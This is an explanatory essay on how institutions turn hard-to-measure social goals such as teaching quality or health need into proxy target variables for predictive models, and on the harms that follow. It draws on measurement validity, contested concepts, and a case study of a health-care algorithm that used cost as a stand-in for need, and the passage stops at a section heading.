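# Social goals that are hard to measure, and the harm done when models optimise stand-ins for them

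## How a social goal becomes a number for a model to optimise

Schools, lenders and employers have long used records of past cases to decide about new ones, and many now leave part of that work to statistical models. For each past case, a developer gives the model what the institution knew beforehand, such as an applicant's grades, and what happened later. The model fits a pattern linking the two, which the institution uses to score the next applicant. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) point out in their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* that much of what vendors sell for this purpose as artificial intelligence is statistics that has barely changed in decades. Newer systems share the basic design. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) apply one analysis to old and new systems alike, from a regression on a few numbers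 to a large language model that reads text.

A school wants good teaching and an employer wants good work, but no record of what happened later measures either directly. Records contain test scores, sales figures, missed payments and managers' reviews. The developer picks one of these, the model predicts it, and the institution treats the prediction as if it were about the original goal. Different people carry out the five steps of this substitution.

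### Five steps, from goal to objective

Take a school that wants to hire twenty tutors for pupils who have fallen behind, and that has four hundred applicants.

The *goal* is the social end that the decision should serve. In this case, the head teacher and governors set the goal, which is for these pupils to learn what they have missed. There are usually several goals at this stage, and they are usually loosely defined. The head may also want the pupils to stop dreading mathematics and their parents to stop complaining. An agency that sells tutoring might start from a different goal, such as repeat custom, and every later step would be based on that.

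The next step is to name a *construct*, an abstract quality that people have to infer because they can't observe it directly. The school's managers might choose "tutoring quality". That name is already a decision, because it attributes the pupils' progress to the tutor rather than to, say, the number of hours or the size of the group. Some constructs exist only because an institution needed them. Barocas and colleagues note that creditworthiness came out of the problem of how to lend successfully to consumers, and is not an inherent property of people.

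A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for the construct. When a developer trains a model to predict the proxy, it becomes the *target variable*. The school could use the test-score growth of a tutor's pupils, how long tutors stay, or what clients think of them. HireVue, which sells automated assessments of job candidates, chose client ratings of tutor quality when it built a real model for tutors, according to its own white paper, *HireVue's Assessment Science* (Leutner, Liff and colleagues, 2021).

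For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they mostly chose proxies by working backwards from the data they already had. One, working on university admissions, proposed predicting whether a student's college grade point average (GPA) would exceed 3.0, because other teams had used that cut-off in similar projects.

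The choice can also emerge from weeks of bargaining. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months that one of the two researchers spent inside a corporate data science team. One of the firm's subsidiaries sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and its project manager asked for better "leads". The business staff decided that a good lead was one a dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their approval records, so the team turned to predicting credit scores, and then, because the scores came in untidy ranges, to predicting whether a score was above 500. Each step was reasonable, but together they formed what the researchers call a "chain of proxies", which left the target variable several steps away from what the project manager had asked for. The company eventually halted the project because the model could not sort people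 near the 500 line much better than a coin flip, not because the target had moved away from the original aim.

A *label* is the recorded value of the target variable for one person, such as a former tutor's average rating of 4.6 out of 5. Parents and pupils produce the ratings by filling in a form, without knowing that they are setting a hiring standard. Somebody also has to word the question and decide how many ratings a tutor needs before the average counts and how to handle missing replies. These seemingly clerical choices change the numbers the model learns from.

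Last comes the *objective*, the formula that training makes as small (or as large) as it can. A common one is the sum of squared errors:

(r(x₁) − y₁)² + (r(x₂) − y₂)² + … + (r(xₙ) − yₙ)²

Here x₁ is what the school knew about the first past tutor at the time of application, y₁ is that tutor's label, and r(x₁) is the model's estimate of the label. The data scientist chooses the formula, often by convention, and the conventional choice can be a poor one. One person Guerdan and colleagues interviewed was building an essay scorer with a six-point scale and at first judged models by the most prominent metric in the research literature. The more accurate model handled twos to fives well but never awarded a six. Some students refused to accept this and wrote thirty to sixty attempts at an essay. The decision rule also has an objective, which for the school is to hire the twenty applicants with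 the highest predicted ratings.

### What training does, and what "accuracy" refers to

Training usually starts with arbitrary weights on the facts in each application (years of experience, subject, answers at interview), which the model uses to estimate a rating for every past tutor. The software compares the estimates with the labels, adjusts the weights to reduce the total error, and repeats the process. The developer then checks the finished model on tutors whose records were left out of the training.

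None of this measures how much pupils learn. Suppose one past tutor more or less did the pupils' homework for them and was rated 4.8 on average, while another made them struggle through it, was rated 3.9, and taught them more. A model that estimates both averages exactly has zero error, but it will steer the school towards applicants who resemble the first tutor. More data and a better algorithm would not help, because there is no error left to remove.

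Accuracy is formally defined as P(Y = Ŷ), the probability that the model's output Ŷ matches the target variable Y. This definition leaves out the construct that Y stands in for. Testing on new cases doesn't reveal any gap between Y and the construct, because the test labels come from the same forms as the training labels. Passi and Barocas write that when the same process has mislabelled both sets, "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes".

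Leutner and colleagues report an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.71 for HireVue's tutor model, from an initial sample of 6,345. AUC measures ranking. If one tutor with high ratings and one with low ratings are drawn at random, the model ranks the high-rated tutor above the other about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a real improvement on guessing at ratings, but whether the model also predicts good tutoring depends on how well clients can judge tutors. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) singles out tutor ratings as a doubtful case because students' ratings of their instructors are notoriously biased.

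Some researchers state the substitution openly. In *Productivity and Selection of Human Capital with Machine Learning*, Chalfin, Danieli and colleagues (2016) built a model to help districts decide which teachers should get tenure, and they write that they assume schools make this decision to promote learning "as measured by test scores". *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) identifies a similar assumption in EVAAS, a statistical model that estimates teachers' effectiveness, which is that students' test scores fully capture that effectiveness. Readers who accept such an assumption can treat accuracy in predicting the label as accuracy in predicting the goal. Checking the assumption requires evidence of construct validity (how far a measure captures the construct), which an accuracy figure cannot provide. In practice, an accuracy figure is often the only evidence available. Liu and colleagues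 write that most deployed systems have benchmarks for predictive accuracy but no mechanism that holds them to better outcomes.

### Rules, imitation and prediction

The tutor model predicts a future outcome. Institutions also automate decisions by turning written rules into software, and by training models to imitate people's past judgements. Wang and colleagues illustrate the differences with four imaginary ways for a college to choose its students. All four use a proxy, though not all in the same place.

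| How the college chooses | Kind of automation | Where the proxy enters |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone with a test score above a threshold and at least one extracurricular activity | Written rule | In the criteria: the score stands in for ability, the activity for some wider contribution |
| Train a model on admissions officers' past decisions | Imitation | In the label: an officer's yes stands in for "deserved a place" |
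| Rank high schools by predicted college performance, and admit students from certain schools | Prediction about groups | In the target variable, and again when a school's rank stands in for the individual applicant |
| Predict each applicant's GPA at the end of the first year, and select those likely to do well | Prediction about individuals | In the target variable: GPA stands in for success at college |

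A written rule needs no label or training, and anyone who reads it can see the proxy, but the proxy can still fail. Barocas and colleagues describe software that assessed whether sick people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. One field recorded foot problems as a sign of need. An assessor entered "none" for an amputee, so the field showed no sign of need.

The proxy is harder to spot when a model learns to imitate the officers' decisions, because it also learns the stand-ins they used. If they took a polished essay as a sign of ability, the model will probably do so too. It may also reach similar decisions in a cruder way. For example, a model that imitates essay graders can do fairly well by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, which good essays tend to contain, without checking whether the argument holds together.

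The table in HireVue's white paper that includes the tutor model also has an example of imitation. The target for the flight attendant model was "hiring outcomes", presumably whether earlier candidates got the job, and its AUC of 0.81 was the highest of the six models listed. The table classes this target as a performance criterion. But if it does mean who got the job, the AUC shows that the model ranks a candidate recruiters chose above one they turned down 81 times in a hundred. The model may still be unable to predict who will be good at the work. Its score also can't be compared with the tutor model's 0.71, because the two scores measure agreement with different labels.

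Wang and colleagues reserve the term "predictive optimization" for the last row of the table, where a model predicts a future outcome for an individual and somebody uses the prediction to make a decision about them. Its advantage over imitation is that the labels come from events rather than past decision-makers, though often this is only partly true. When the outcome is a manager's review or a client's rating, the model is predicting an opinion, and Barocas and colleagues regard many such systems as disguised imitation of human judgement. The school's tutor model is one of them.

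### Two things called a "proxy"

Writers on algorithms and fairness also use "proxy" in a quite different sense, for an input from which a model can infer a person's race or sex when neither is in the data. Suppose an employer deletes sex from the data before training a model to score programmers' CVs. The data still include the age at which each applicant began programming, which in many societies differs between men and women. Barocas and colleagues call such inputs "redundant encodings". A single one may reveal very little. When they wrote, for example, visiting Pinterest had only a small correlation with being female in the United States. But a browsing history contains many such hints, and together they can identify sex quite accurately. Deleting the starting age as well is not an obvious solution, because years of programming experience also matter to the job.

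The two kinds of proxy differ in what they replace. A client rating replaces tutoring quality, which the school wants to know. The age of starting to program replaces sex, which the employer has tried to avoid knowing. Removing every input that hints at sex would not change how well ratings measure tutoring, and measuring tutoring perfectly would not stop other inputs from hinting at sex. Passi and Barocas use "proxy" in both senses within a page. They also describe a case that combines the two, in which an employer could deliberately choose a target variable because it tracks race. From here on, "proxy" means only a stand-in for the thing wanted.

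### Why institutions want a number at all

Consistency is one reason for a school to accept this awkward substitution rather than have experienced staff interview applicants. Two interviewers may disagree about the same person, and one interviewer may change his mind within days. A fixed score treats identical applications identically, so applicants know that the result did not depend on who opened the file. But consistency alone is a low bar, since, as Barocas and colleagues remark, a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is also consistent.

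Models can also do better than the people they replace, at least on the recorded outcome. Chalfin and colleagues studied 1,949 officers whom the Philadelphia police hired in the 1990s. They estimated that replacing the tenth of officers a model ranked as riskiest with officers from the middle of its ranking would have cut shootings by 4.8% (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 8.8%). Using the department's own ranking instead gave an estimated increase of 1.5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. The evidence for the model is modest, because the first interval only just excludes zero, but it concerns an outcome that matters in itself.

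Cost also affects both the decision to automate and the choice of proxy. Wang and colleagues report that Upstart, an online lender, says it fully automates 73% of its loans. Client ratings are free, whereas testing pupils costs money and takes up lesson time. A data scientist at a mathematics tutoring platform told Guerdan and colleagues that he or she would not recommend more testing even where it was possible, because it takes time out of a crowded school calendar. That is a respectable reason to accept an imperfect measure, and it shows that people can choose what Barocas and colleagues call a "target of convenience" without being careless.

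A numerical target also makes a judgement look objective. Somebody chose client ratings as the target earlier on, but the rule for choosing tutors seems to come out of the data, and a rejected applicant who objects appears to be arguing with a fact. Having to choose a target can also be useful. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, whose work on American housing assistance Barocas and colleagues discuss, found housing authorities placing veterans ahead of households with crushing rents, for reasons they rarely made explicit. If those authorities had needed a target variable, they would have had to write down what the programme was for, and others could have disputed it.

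However, people can write a target down without examining it. The data scientists in the interview study tolerated flaws in validity if the stakes seemed low or the alternative was expensive, while several held to strict cut-offs for predictive performance. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is because performance, unlike validity, can be reduced to one number. One interviewee decided whether to proceed with a project by checking whether its AUC reached 0.7. HireVue's tutor model would pass that test regardless of what its clients' ratings measure.

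## What makes a social outcome resist measurement

An AUC cannot show whether clients' ratings measure good tutoring. Other evidence can, but it is much easier to gather for some constructs than for others. *Measurement and Fairness* explains why by comparing a person's height with their socioeconomic status.

### An easy case and a hard one

Even height involves some choices. Whoever takes the measurement has to decide whether hair and shoes count, and for a wheelchair user, sitting height may matter more than standing height. Once people agree on such points, only the error in the readings remains. The usual model of it is

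ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where h is the person's true height, ĥₙ is the nth reading and εₙ is the error in that reading. If the errors average zero, they cancel out as the readings accumulate. Suppose a single reading is typically off by 1 cm. The average of 25 independent readings will typically be off by only 0.2 cm.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that tend to go in the same direction. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging a million profiles would give a precise figure that was still too high, and would make the gap between the sexes look wider than it is. This error is *systematic*, because its size depends on who is reporting.

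Socioeconomic status means someone's social and economic position relative to other people. Researchers cannot measure it directly, so they infer it from income, wealth, education, occupation and sometimes other abstractions, such as cultural capital. The simplest approach is to assume that status equals income, but a researcher could also assume that income rises with the square of status. Income data alone cannot show which assumption is right. Either assumption places a wealthy artist who earns very little near the bottom, however accurate the wage records are.

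### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is whether a measure gives the same answer when the thing measured has not changed. Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, failed this test. Its software added up the wages that reached a claimant's account in a one-month window, which began when the person applied. Someone who earned £1,000 a month, with paydays on 30 March and 29 April, could have both payments fall in one window. The system then treated the person as earning £2,000 a month and cut the benefit. The developers could have found the fault by moving the start date and checking whether the income figure changed. (A changed score is not always a fault. Adults really do get shorter as they age.)

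A reliable measure can still be wrong. A tape measure missing its first two centimetres gives the same wrong height every day. Construct validity covers errors like this, and *Measurement and Fairness* divides it into seven aspects. The table applies them to income as a measure of socioeconomic status.

| Aspect | What to ask | Income as a measure of status |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Mostly: a chief executive ranks above a barista |
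| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No: it omits wealth, education and occupation |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of the same construct? | Partly: an index that also counts wealth and education would rank some people differently |
| Discriminant validity | Does it vary with other constructs only as much as it should? | Some link with gender makes sense, but a perfect one would mean that it measured something else |
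| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that did not go into it? | To some extent: it should help to predict what people buy, at least among the richest and poorest |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it bear out what researchers already believe about the construct? | Mostly: people on low incomes have worse health, though wealthy students are an exception |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Universal Credit underpaid many claimants with irregular paydays |

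Predictive validity concerns whether a measure predicts things, other than the target variable, that should follow from the construct, so it differs from the accuracy that developers report.

Consequential validity differs from the other kinds of validity because a measure can apparently do harm and still be correct. In *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, Jacobs (2021) accepts that it is not obviously part of validity, but defends including it with the testing researcher Samuel Messick's argument that how people define a measure changes how they use it, and eventually how they understand the construct. For example, if an employer measures "employee quality" by past salary, existing pay gaps between men and women are recorded as differences in quality, and the next pay decisions reinforce those gaps.

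Checks against other measures can also mislead. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest as a new offence. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests. This agreement would look like convergent validity, even though all the tools would miss the same unrecorded crimes and count the same false arrests.

Failures of discriminant validity are easy to overlook when software computes the measure from text. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, criticise research that converts documents into embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar texts close together) and then uses the distance between two documents as a measure of novelty or creativity. Suppose that an embedding separates neatly into a part c for the ideas and a part z for everything else, such as topic and style. The squared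 distance between documents i and j is then

‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖² + ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

A measure of novelty might add the squares of a paper's differences from earlier work in ideas and in topic. A paper that differs by 2 in ideas and 1 in topic would score 4 + 1 = 5. Another that differs by 1 in ideas and 3 in topic would score 1 + 9 = 10, twice as high, although its ideas are less new. In publications from 2021 to 2025, Li and colleagues found researchers using nearly identical measures for different and sometimes contradictory constructs. One remedy they propose is to have a language model rewrite the text without its claims to novelty, then subtract the rewritten version's score from the original's.

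### Many parts and one score

Some social outcomes are hard to measure because they have several parts that don't rise and fall together. Researchers can test for this by ranking the same people separately on each part. If the rankings agree, almost any part will do as a proxy, but if they differ, somebody has to decide how much each part counts.

Suppose the school hiring tutors wants pupils to learn mathematics and to stop dreading it. It scores two tutors out of ten on each:

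| | Learning | Less dread | Total if learning counts for 70% | Total if each counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor A | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Tutor B | 5 | 7 | 5.6 | 6.0 |

Tutor A scores higher overall if learning counts for more than four sevenths of the total, and otherwise Tutor B does. More accurate scores would not help the school choose the weight, because the weight depends on how much learning the school would give up for a given reduction in dread.

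Sociologists call this *commensuration*, the comparison of unlike things on a common scale. The foreword *What Numbers Do* observes that once people have a number, they see differences of degree rather than kind. Tutor A and Tutor B are good at different things, but on the common scale one is simply better. A school with one vacancy has to choose somehow, so ranking them isn't necessarily a mistake. But it gives power to whoever sets the weights. People who call two things incommensurable are often resisting that power because they don't want one of the two traded away.

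### Disagreement that more facts would not settle

The head and the parents might eventually agree on a weight, but some such disputes never end. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie contrasts two claims about a picture. If one person says it is in oils and another says tempera, they agree on what the words mean, so examining the paint can settle the matter. But they may agree on every fact about the picture and still disagree about whether it is a work of art.

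Gallie explains the second kind of dispute with an imaginary championship in a game something like skittles. There are no points, judges or end of season, and the champions are whichever team plays the game best. Every team needs some speed, direction, height, swerve and spin in its bowling, but each team emphasises a different one. Supporters can all see which team currently has the largest following, but they still consider their own team the true champions and give reasons for their view.

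An *essentially contested* concept, in Gallie's sense, credits somebody with a valued achievement, as "the champions" does. The achievement has several parts, which people can rank differently in importance without contradicting themselves, and changing circumstances can alter what counts as achieving it. People who use the concept know that others use it differently, and they defend their own use.

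Gallie argues that the supporters are disagreeing about the same thing, against the objection that they are merely confused and have given one name to fast bowling and straight bowling. All the teams learned the game from the same exemplar, an earlier team or tradition whose play they all accept as the way to play, but each has emphasised different features of it. This suggests testing the dispute by offering separate prizes for the fastest and the straightest bowling. If that ends the argument, it was a confusion over words, but if the supporters still want to know who played best, the concept is contested.

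Bowker and Atkinson (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, apply the idea to medical education. An older account of professionalism centres on detachment, autonomy and self-regulation, and a newer one on collaboration, transparency and accountability to society. Supporters of both trace their view to the physician William Osler. Bowker and Atkinson conclude that no review of the evidence could produce an agreed definition, because the dispute is about what the profession owes society. They point out that systematic reviews keep failing to find a consensus, but ordinary confusion would have the same result. The shared appeal to Osler is better evidence that the concept is essentially contested, because he fits the role of the exemplar in Gallie's account.

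Teaching quality meets most of Gallie's conditions, although it is less clear that everyone has the same exemplary teachers in mind. *Measurement and Fairness* treats most of the constructs in its case studies, including teacher effectiveness, as relatively uncontested. That is plausible if "effectiveness" already means getting pupils to learn a set curriculum, but then much of the argument about good teaching happened before anyone chose the term "effectiveness".

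### Why disputed outcomes attract numbers

The historian Theodore Porter, in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), gives a reason to expect institutions to score things that people can't agree on. He calls quantification a "technology of distance", meaning that it suits people who do not know or trust one another, because anyone can check whether an official followed the rules. In small, close-knit groups, people rely more on judgement.

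Porter's main example is cost-benefit analysis, which the US Army Corps of Engineers developed under pressure from powerful opponents. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before the project could be authorised. Electricity companies and railways, which disliked public dams and canals, sent representatives to Congress to challenge the Corps's figures. Its conflict with another federal agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, was worse. Both agencies wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, and a presidential directive made the choice depend on whether irrigation or flood control would bring the greater benefit. Their methods of calculating benefits gave contradictory answers. The open conflict lasted more than a decade. Afterwards, officials pushed for uniform methods, which reduced the agencies' freedom to use their own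 judgement.

American accountants lost a similar argument in the 1920s and 1930s. Some of their leaders held that figures alone mislead and that readers need an expert to interpret them. Regulators, worried about investors' confidence, insisted on standard categories. Porter sees this as a sign of a weak profession, since a stronger one would have kept the right to interpret its own numbers.

These cases show that an institution can adopt a number because people disagree about an outcome, even if nobody has found a good way to measure it. They come from American dams and company accounts, so they don't prove that distrust explains the use of numbers in schools or banks. Porter also sees merit in using numbers, saying in an interview in Triple Canopy's *the greatest number* that strict rules enforce "a kind of equality", because nobody gets special treatment.

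### Results that are late, shared, altered or tied to a context

People can agree completely on what they want and still be unable to measure it, sometimes because the result appears only after the institution has to make its next decision. A primary school that wants its pupils to become adults who read for pleasure would have to wait fifteen years to find out, and by then many of the teachers would have left. Institutions therefore set a cut-off. COMPAS, for example, counts arrests within two years, which gives its developers data reasonably quickly but misses any change that takes longer.

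Several people can also contribute to one result. Suppose a pupil has two tutors and gains 12 points on a test. The tutors might have contributed 6 points each, or 11 and 1, and the score would be the same. Their individual contributions can be measured only if some record could distinguish between the possible splits. If the contributions simply add together, it would help to have results from a second pupil who spent more time with one of the tutors. But if one tutor's explanations make the other's exercises useful, there may be no correct split. Value-added models, which attribute to teachers the part of students' test-score growth that the models cannot otherwise explain, usually assume that contributions add.

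Social outcomes are also hard to measure because an institution's decision can change them. This has happened if the record would have been different had the institution decided the other way. *Towards a Just Theory of Measurement* (Andrus and Gilbert, 2019) describes a programme that gives homeless people short-term housing. People who get it have less contact with shelters and the police because they now have somewhere to sleep. If the programme used such contact to measure need, these people would seem to need less help, though they might soon be homeless again. Lenders face the same difficulty because a borrower's risk of default (failure to repay as agreed) depends partly on the terms of the loan.

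Finally, the same score can mean different things in different places. Researchers can check for this by using other evidence about the construct to compare people from different settings who have the same score. Andrus and Gilbert give the example of a 3 out of 5 on an Advanced Placement exam, a college-level test that American students take in high school. The score suggests that a student at a prestigious private school barely passed, but it may be a sign of great determination in a student at a poorly resourced school. A model that has only the score can't allow for this difference, as an admissions officer who knows the schools can.

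### Six outcomes compared

The grades in the table show how strongly each source of resistance affects three pairs of outcomes. They are judgements, and some could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

| Outcome | Many parts | Contested meaning | Late results | Shared credit | Altered by the decision | Depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of one fixed loan | Low | Low | Some | Low | Some | Low |
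| Creditworthiness | Some | Some | Some | Some | High | High |
| Sales made | Low | Low | Low | Some | Some | Low |
| Job performance | High | Some | Some | High | Some | High |
| Test performance | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Teaching quality | High | High | High | High | Some | High |

In each pair, the narrow outcome is easier to measure because somebody has already decided details that the broad one leaves open. If a bank lends £5,000 at a fixed rate for three years, a clerk can look up whether the customer repaid it. Creditworthiness also covers whether the customer would repay other sums, on other terms, or after losing a job. Test performance gets the lowest grades because here it means only the score on one test on one day, which is narrower than whether the student knows the subject.

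A salesperson's sales are easy to count, but the number partly reflects other people's decisions and work, since a manager decides who gets the good territory and colleagues may have found the customers.

Even narrow outcomes can be hard to measure when people hide them. Whether an adult has hurt a particular child is a narrow question, but Andrus and Gilbert note that abuse is hard to confirm unless the child dies or nearly dies. The tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to screen abuse reports therefore predicts whether someone will report the family again and whether the county will remove the child from the home. Families who escape notice may never appear in the records of either outcome.

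### Should some goals never be a model's objective?

Critics of automated decisions often argue that certain goals should not be model objectives at all. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A model can only pursue a number, so a goal can become its objective only through a target variable.
2. For some goals, every target variable that anyone can record leaves out part of what people want.
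3. What it leaves out is not random. It is greater for some people than for others, or it depends on whose idea of the goal the developers adopted.
4. Nobody can measure this gap and correct for it, because that would require a separate and better measure of the goal.
5. An institution should not let a formula settle a serious decision if it cannot tell whether higher scores mean better results.
6. Such goals should therefore not be model objectives.

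The argument can't rely on imperfection alone, because every measure is imperfect, including a ruler, and nobody could optimise anything if that ruled out an objective. But random errors in height cancel out with repetition, and where errors are systematic, as on the dating sites, a researcher can use a tape measure to find out by how much people exaggerate. Teaching quality has no equivalent direct measurement. The common objection that every measure is imperfect therefore doesn't refute the third and fourth steps, though it does mean that critics have to establish them separately for each goal.

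Douglas Hubbard, who runs a consultancy that measures supposedly intangible things for its clients, gives a more ambitious reply in *Explaining 'How to Measure Anything'* (2014). He argues that everything that matters has observable consequences, so observation can always reduce uncertainty about it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he defines measurement as a reduction in uncertainty, expressed as a quantity. A measure does not have to be complete or even very good to be worth having.

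Suppose the school must choose between two tutors who look equally promising, and the better one would produce 10 more points of learning. A coin toss gains it 5 of those points on average, and a trial lesson that identifies the better tutor 70% of the time gains it 7. The lesson is a crude measure, but it adds 2 points on average, so the school should hold it if it costs less than those points are worth. Hubbard also reports that clients in more than 80 analyses had nearly always measured the wrong things, neglecting the quantities they knew least about. People who worry about convenient targets could cite that finding too.

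This is a good answer to anyone who thinks teaching quality cannot be measured. It also weakens the second step of the argument, because several partial measures together may leave out less than any one of them. But the calculation assumed that the school wants points of learning. If the parents care more about easing their children's dread of mathematics, the value of the trial lesson changes, and observing tutors cannot show which aim should come first. Hubbard's method starts only after somebody has defined the decision and settled what counts as a good result. Using a measure to reduce uncertainty about a construct is also more modest than making that measure the only thing a model maximises.

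The optimists' view has a long history in education. Linacre (2000), in *The Hunt for the Correct Quotation*, traces the slogan "Whatever exists at all exists in some amount" to a chapter on school tests that the psychologist Edward Thorndike published in 1918. In 1939 William McCall added that anything that exists in amount can be measured. But Thorndike also warned in the same chapter, in a passage reprinted as *"No Child Left Behind" Criticized Long in Advance*, that "a vast output of mediocre tests" would harm quantitative science in education more than outright opposition would.

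Michell (2012) argues in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* that people can put things in order even when the things don't differ in the amount of anything. One prison may be more secure than another because it has a wall, and a third more secure still because its guards are better trained. These two differences are of different kinds, so there may be no answer to whether one is twice as large as the other. Alfred Binet, who devised the first intelligence scale, thought the same of intelligence. He described his scale as a classification, although he added that "for the necessities of practice this classification is equivalent to a measure".

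Binet's concession matters for models because training them takes more than a ranking. A school that only wants the best twenty applicants needs only their order, but an objective that adds up squared errors treats a one-point mistake as equally serious anywhere on the scale. On an essay scale, the step from two to three may mean learning to write in paragraphs, and the step from five to six may mean having something original to say. Michell proves only that nobody may assume the steps on such scales are equal, not that they are always unequal.

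After these replies, the argument still applies to goals like teaching quality, where people disagree about the aim and have no independent check on the proxy. It has little force against predicting whether a borrower will repay a fixed loan, provided the lender does not present the prediction as a verdict on the borrower's character. It also does not rule out measuring a contested construct for purposes other than maximising it. The school must still hire somebody, whether or not it uses a model. Bowker and Atkinson make the same point about medical educators, who eventually have to decide whether a trainee is competent. They recommend that assessors combine several assessments with expert judgement, state openly which idea of competence they are using, and treat the pass mark as a commitment they must be ready to defend.

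## How accurate prediction of the wrong target causes harm

A proxy can do harm even when everyone agrees on the goal and nobody changes their behaviour because of the model. One cause is target error, the difference between the target variable and the construct. For any one person,

y = y* + e

where y is the label, y* is the true value of the construct and e is the target error. The developer's records contain only y. What e does to the predictions depends on whether it is random or systematic.

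### Random and systematic error

Suppose the school hiring tutors could score true tutoring quality out of 100, and that a set of past tutors with similar applications all deserve 60. Client ratings, converted to the same scale, are typically 10 points too high or too low, for reasons unrelated to anything in the application. These errors cancel out as ratings accumulate, so with enough data the model's estimate for this kind of applicant settles at 60. When data are scarce, random error makes predictions less precise. It also makes a model look worse than it is, because even one that correctly predicted 60 for all these tutors would miss their ratings by about 10 points. Random error can still affect groups unequally if it is larger for one of them, as happens with some credit scores.

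Now suppose that clients also take 8 points off tutors who trained abroad. The estimate for those tutors settles at 52. More data does not move it, and the ratings of held-out tutors average 52 too. In symbols, a model that minimises squared error comes to predict

E[y | x] = E[y* | x] + E[e | x]

where E[… | x] means the average among people whose applications contain the facts x. The last term is zero for random error. For tutors who trained abroad it is −8, and the model learns it as if it were part of their quality. (An error that is the same for everybody does not affect a ranking. If clients overrated every tutor by 5 points, the school would still hire the same twenty.)

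*Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025) points out that a label can be right on average across a population but too low for one group and too high for another.

### Equal need, unequal cost

Recorded spending on health care often contains this kind of error. For example, two groups of 100 patients might each have needs running evenly from 1 to 100. A patient's cost is their need multiplied by their access to care, which is 1.0 in the first group and 0.7 in the second, perhaps because the second group lives further from a clinic. A programme offers extra nursing to everyone with a predicted cost of at least 70, and its model predicts every cost perfectly.

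Patients in the first group qualify with a need of 70, while those in the second must have a need of 100, because 100 × 0.7 = 70. The programme therefore enrols 31 people from the first group and one from the second. If it had ranked patients by need, the same 32 places would have gone to the 16 neediest in each group. Fifteen people in the first group with needs of 70 to 84 take the places of fifteen in the second with needs of 85 to 99.

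The model can do this without knowing which group each patient belongs to, because last year's bill already reflects the patient's access to care. Someone who knew the access figures for both groups could divide each patient's cost by the figure for that patient's group, but finding those figures would require measuring need separately.

### A health programme that used cost for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this pattern in a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outsiders can rarely examine such a model closely, but these researchers had its inputs, scores and target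 variable, as well as the patients' medical records.

The study covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The main sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all of them insured. The model predicted each patient's total medical spending from the previous year's insurance claims, which included diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

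If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score should have been equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than White patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Tests also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. The researchers calculated from earlier studies that the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

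The same comparison for cost showed almost no gap. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. The model was well *calibrated* for cost, meaning that people with the same score had roughly the same average cost whatever their race. Both findings can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, including transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudice, but don't separate their effects. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to White doctors.

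To estimate the size of the error, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital should not expect the same rise from retraining the model, because the simulation used patients' actual numbers of chronic conditions, which a model can only predict.

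A second experiment is closer to the choice a developer faces. The researchers trained three new models the same way, each on a different label, using two thirds of the data, and tested them on the rest. The table shows what patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores accounted for.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
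|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while lowering the share of costs by 4.4 percentage points and raising the share of conditions by 4.3. A developer who looked only at the cost and condition figures might think the choice of label was minor.

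Doctors corrected little of the error. Of the patients the programme enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within the same score bands would have given 26.9%.

The model's maker then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The maker and the researchers tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

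### How good was the new label?

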